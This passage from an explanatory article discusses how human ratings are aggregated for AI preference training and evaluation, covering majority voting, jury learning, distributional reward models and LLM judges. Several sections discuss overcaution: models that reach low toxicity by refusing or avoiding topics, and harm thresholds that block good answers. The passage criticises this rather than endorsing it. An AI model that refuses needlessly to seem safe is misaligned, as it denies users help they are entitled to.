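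But the five rules produced different amounts of training data. Keeping every rating provided about three times as many labels as majority voting and roughly 20 times as many as keeping only unanimous items. Ali and colleagues equalised the number of ratings when they compared groups, but do not report doing so for the five rules. Using one rater's rating per item also leaves individual judgements uncombined, but provides a third as much data as keeping every rating. It reduced toxicity far less than keeping every rating did, so the quantity of data probably matters.

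The number of labels cannot fully explain the results, because averaging used as many labels as majority voting and did almost as well as keeping every rating. Averaging hides disagreement by turning several ratings into one, but it may have worked better than majority voting because it used all the ratings, which majority voting often could not. For example, if three people rate an answer 2, 4 and 5, no rating is the most common, so the study's majority rule would pick one of the three at random, while the average rounds to 4. With only about three raters and five options, such ties must have been frequent, which may be why majority voting barely beat a single rater.

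The results therefore support using all the available ratings more strongly than they support preserving disagreement for its own sake. A fairer test would train on equal numbers of labels, with enough raters per item for a meaningful majority. It would also report how many pairs of preferred and rejected answers each rule produced, since the model is trained on these pairs.

When the researchers reduced the five-point scale to "agree" or "disagree", toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242, although the change also removed the neutral ratings. When they trained for lower toxicity and higher emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation lowered toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.020 for a form of reinforcement learning.

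### Why lower toxicity is not less rater bias

Toxicity scores measure the model's answers rather than the raters' judgements, so toxicity can fall even as rater bias grows. If raters are more easily offended than the target population, a model trained on their ratings may become very polite but avoid subjects that most people would like it to discuss. A model that refused every request would score close to zero for toxicity, whatever its raters' biases.

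The comparison between men and women shows the same problem. Training on women's ratings alone produced less toxic models than training on men's. But lower toxicity does not necessarily mean less bias. An evaluator could lower toxicity by excluding men, but that would add sampling bias if the model is meant to serve all adults.

The toxicity scores also come from GPT-4o-mini, not from the people whose values the models were supposed to learn. Two human experts checked 50 answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o-mini averaged 85%. This suggests the scores are reasonable, but it does not show whether either country's public would agree with them. To measure rater bias, researchers could show the trained models' answers to a new representative sample and ask which behaviour people prefer. They would also need to measure helpfulness, because a model can become less toxic by saying less.

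### Choosing the panel explicitly

All the rules so far accept the rater pool's existing make-up. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) instead let a classifier's user decide whose judgements count. Their system learned to predict how each rater would score the toxicity of a new comment. The user then specified a jury of 12, for example six women and six men with equal numbers from four racial groups. The system repeatedly drew raters who fitted the description, predicted their scores and combined the scores into a verdict.

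The jury system's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, was off by 0.90. A version of the jury system given raters' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modelling individual raters. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12 points, compared with 0.65 for the jury system.

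The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. This shows how much the choice of panel can matter, but not that the new verdicts were better, because that depends on who ought to decide.

The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, which lets readers see how the verdict depends on the panel. At the rates reported earlier for the DICES conversation about the lynching tree, an all-White jury would on average pass the reply, but replacing five of its 12 members with Black raters would just tip the average to unsafe.

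A jury can include only people whose ratings are in the training data. If the Black raters in the data are all young, giving them more seats will not add the views of older Black people. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a successor to this method, applies a related idea to preference judgements, using examples from individual evaluators to simulate their choices.

### Predicting how people will split

A reward model can also predict the whole spread of opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They used an Anthropic dataset in which some raters were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but they left out which instruction applied to each choice. This hidden difference in instructions accounted for 47% of the variation in scores, compared with 11% and 23% for models trained on only one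 kind of judgement.

Using the spread can make a system more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. When the researchers used one of the new models to rank answers by the low end of their range, so that an answer had to look acceptable by both standards, the rate was 13.4%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness was two points lower than the ordinary model's. Ranking by the middle of the range gave a rate of 32.1%, worse than the ordinary model, so the benefit came from ranking by the low end and not from predicting the spread alone.

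Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, taught LLM judges to state what share of people would prefer each answer. In their most successful method, the judge states a probability *p* that a rater will prefer answer B, and then receives a reward based on one rater's actual choice:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here *y* is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 if not. Suppose 70% of people prefer B. A judge that always gives B a 100% chance scores 0.70 on average, one that gives it 50% scores 0.75, and one that gives it 70% scores 0.79. The judge does best by reporting the true split, even though it sees only one choice per item.

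The researchers compared 50,000 items with one label each against 5,000 items with ten labels each. The larger set gave better results, but it also used a different training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labelling plan. With the reward above, a judge based on Google's Gemma 2 typically missed the target share by 28 percentage points. The error was 33 points when the untrained model was asked to reason and then state a probability, and 29 when its confidence was simply rescaled. Part of each error comes from the targets, which were based on only ten votes. The error of a second judge, based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, fell further, from 40 points to 30. Training also made both judges' verdicts depend less on the order of the answers.

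However, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the training and test labels for these judges while playing randomly chosen personas, so the judges did not learn the spread of human opinion. The researchers also tested the judges on 1,000 items labelled by three people each. The Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4, but agreement with a majority does not show whether a judge can tell a 90–10 split from a 60–40 one.

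Better reasoning may not help models capture disagreement among raters. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested 60 set-ups on three tasks. Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became worse at predicting how people disagree. In models trained on human feedback, writing out the reasoning improved these predictions. Perhaps training that rewards one correct answer teaches a model to look for one even when people hold several views.

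Disagreement among several LLM judges is not a good substitute either, because their errors tend to coincide, as Kohli found. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers and compared them with the verdicts of eight LLM judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Five of the eight agreed more strongly with one another than with the other three. A majority vote of all eight predicted people's choices less well than one small model trained on human preferences.

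Even an accurate prediction of the split would leave out who is on each side. Gordon and colleagues point out that someone deciding whether to remove a comment needs to know more than that 40% of people find it toxic. The decision may be different if those 40% are the people it insults.

### One ranking or a fuller report

A company that buys one chatbot for all its staff needs a single choice, not a list of conflicting opinions. If it can offer three, it has more reason to want a list that serves each large group. These purposes can require different rankings of the same models. In the population split 60–40 between opposite rankings, a representative top three would have to include D, E or F. If F came third, a reader who took that to mean third best would be misled, because 60% of people like F least.

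Separate rankings for each task or group avoid this problem, but each is based on fewer votes. In the earlier example, publishing the actual result for every pair would have shown that A beats B. But 100 models make 4,950 pairs, and many would have too few votes to be reliable. An operator could keep the single ranking and add a warning wherever a well-supported pairwise result contradicts it.

Developers face a harder choice, because a model has to respond in some way. On questions of taste, it can ask what the user wants or offer alternatives. However, in their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues found that LLM judges penalised models for asking for clarification when a request was ambiguous, so evaluations would have to stop penalising this. For possible harm, a developer might reject any answer that a sizeable minority finds unacceptable, which would exclude the insulting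 answer A in the first example. But if the threshold is too low, a few careless raters can block a good answer.

Evaluators can store each judgement with an anonymous code for the rater, whichever rule they choose. Other analysts can then apply a different rule or look for factions among the raters, which they could not do with only the majority labels.
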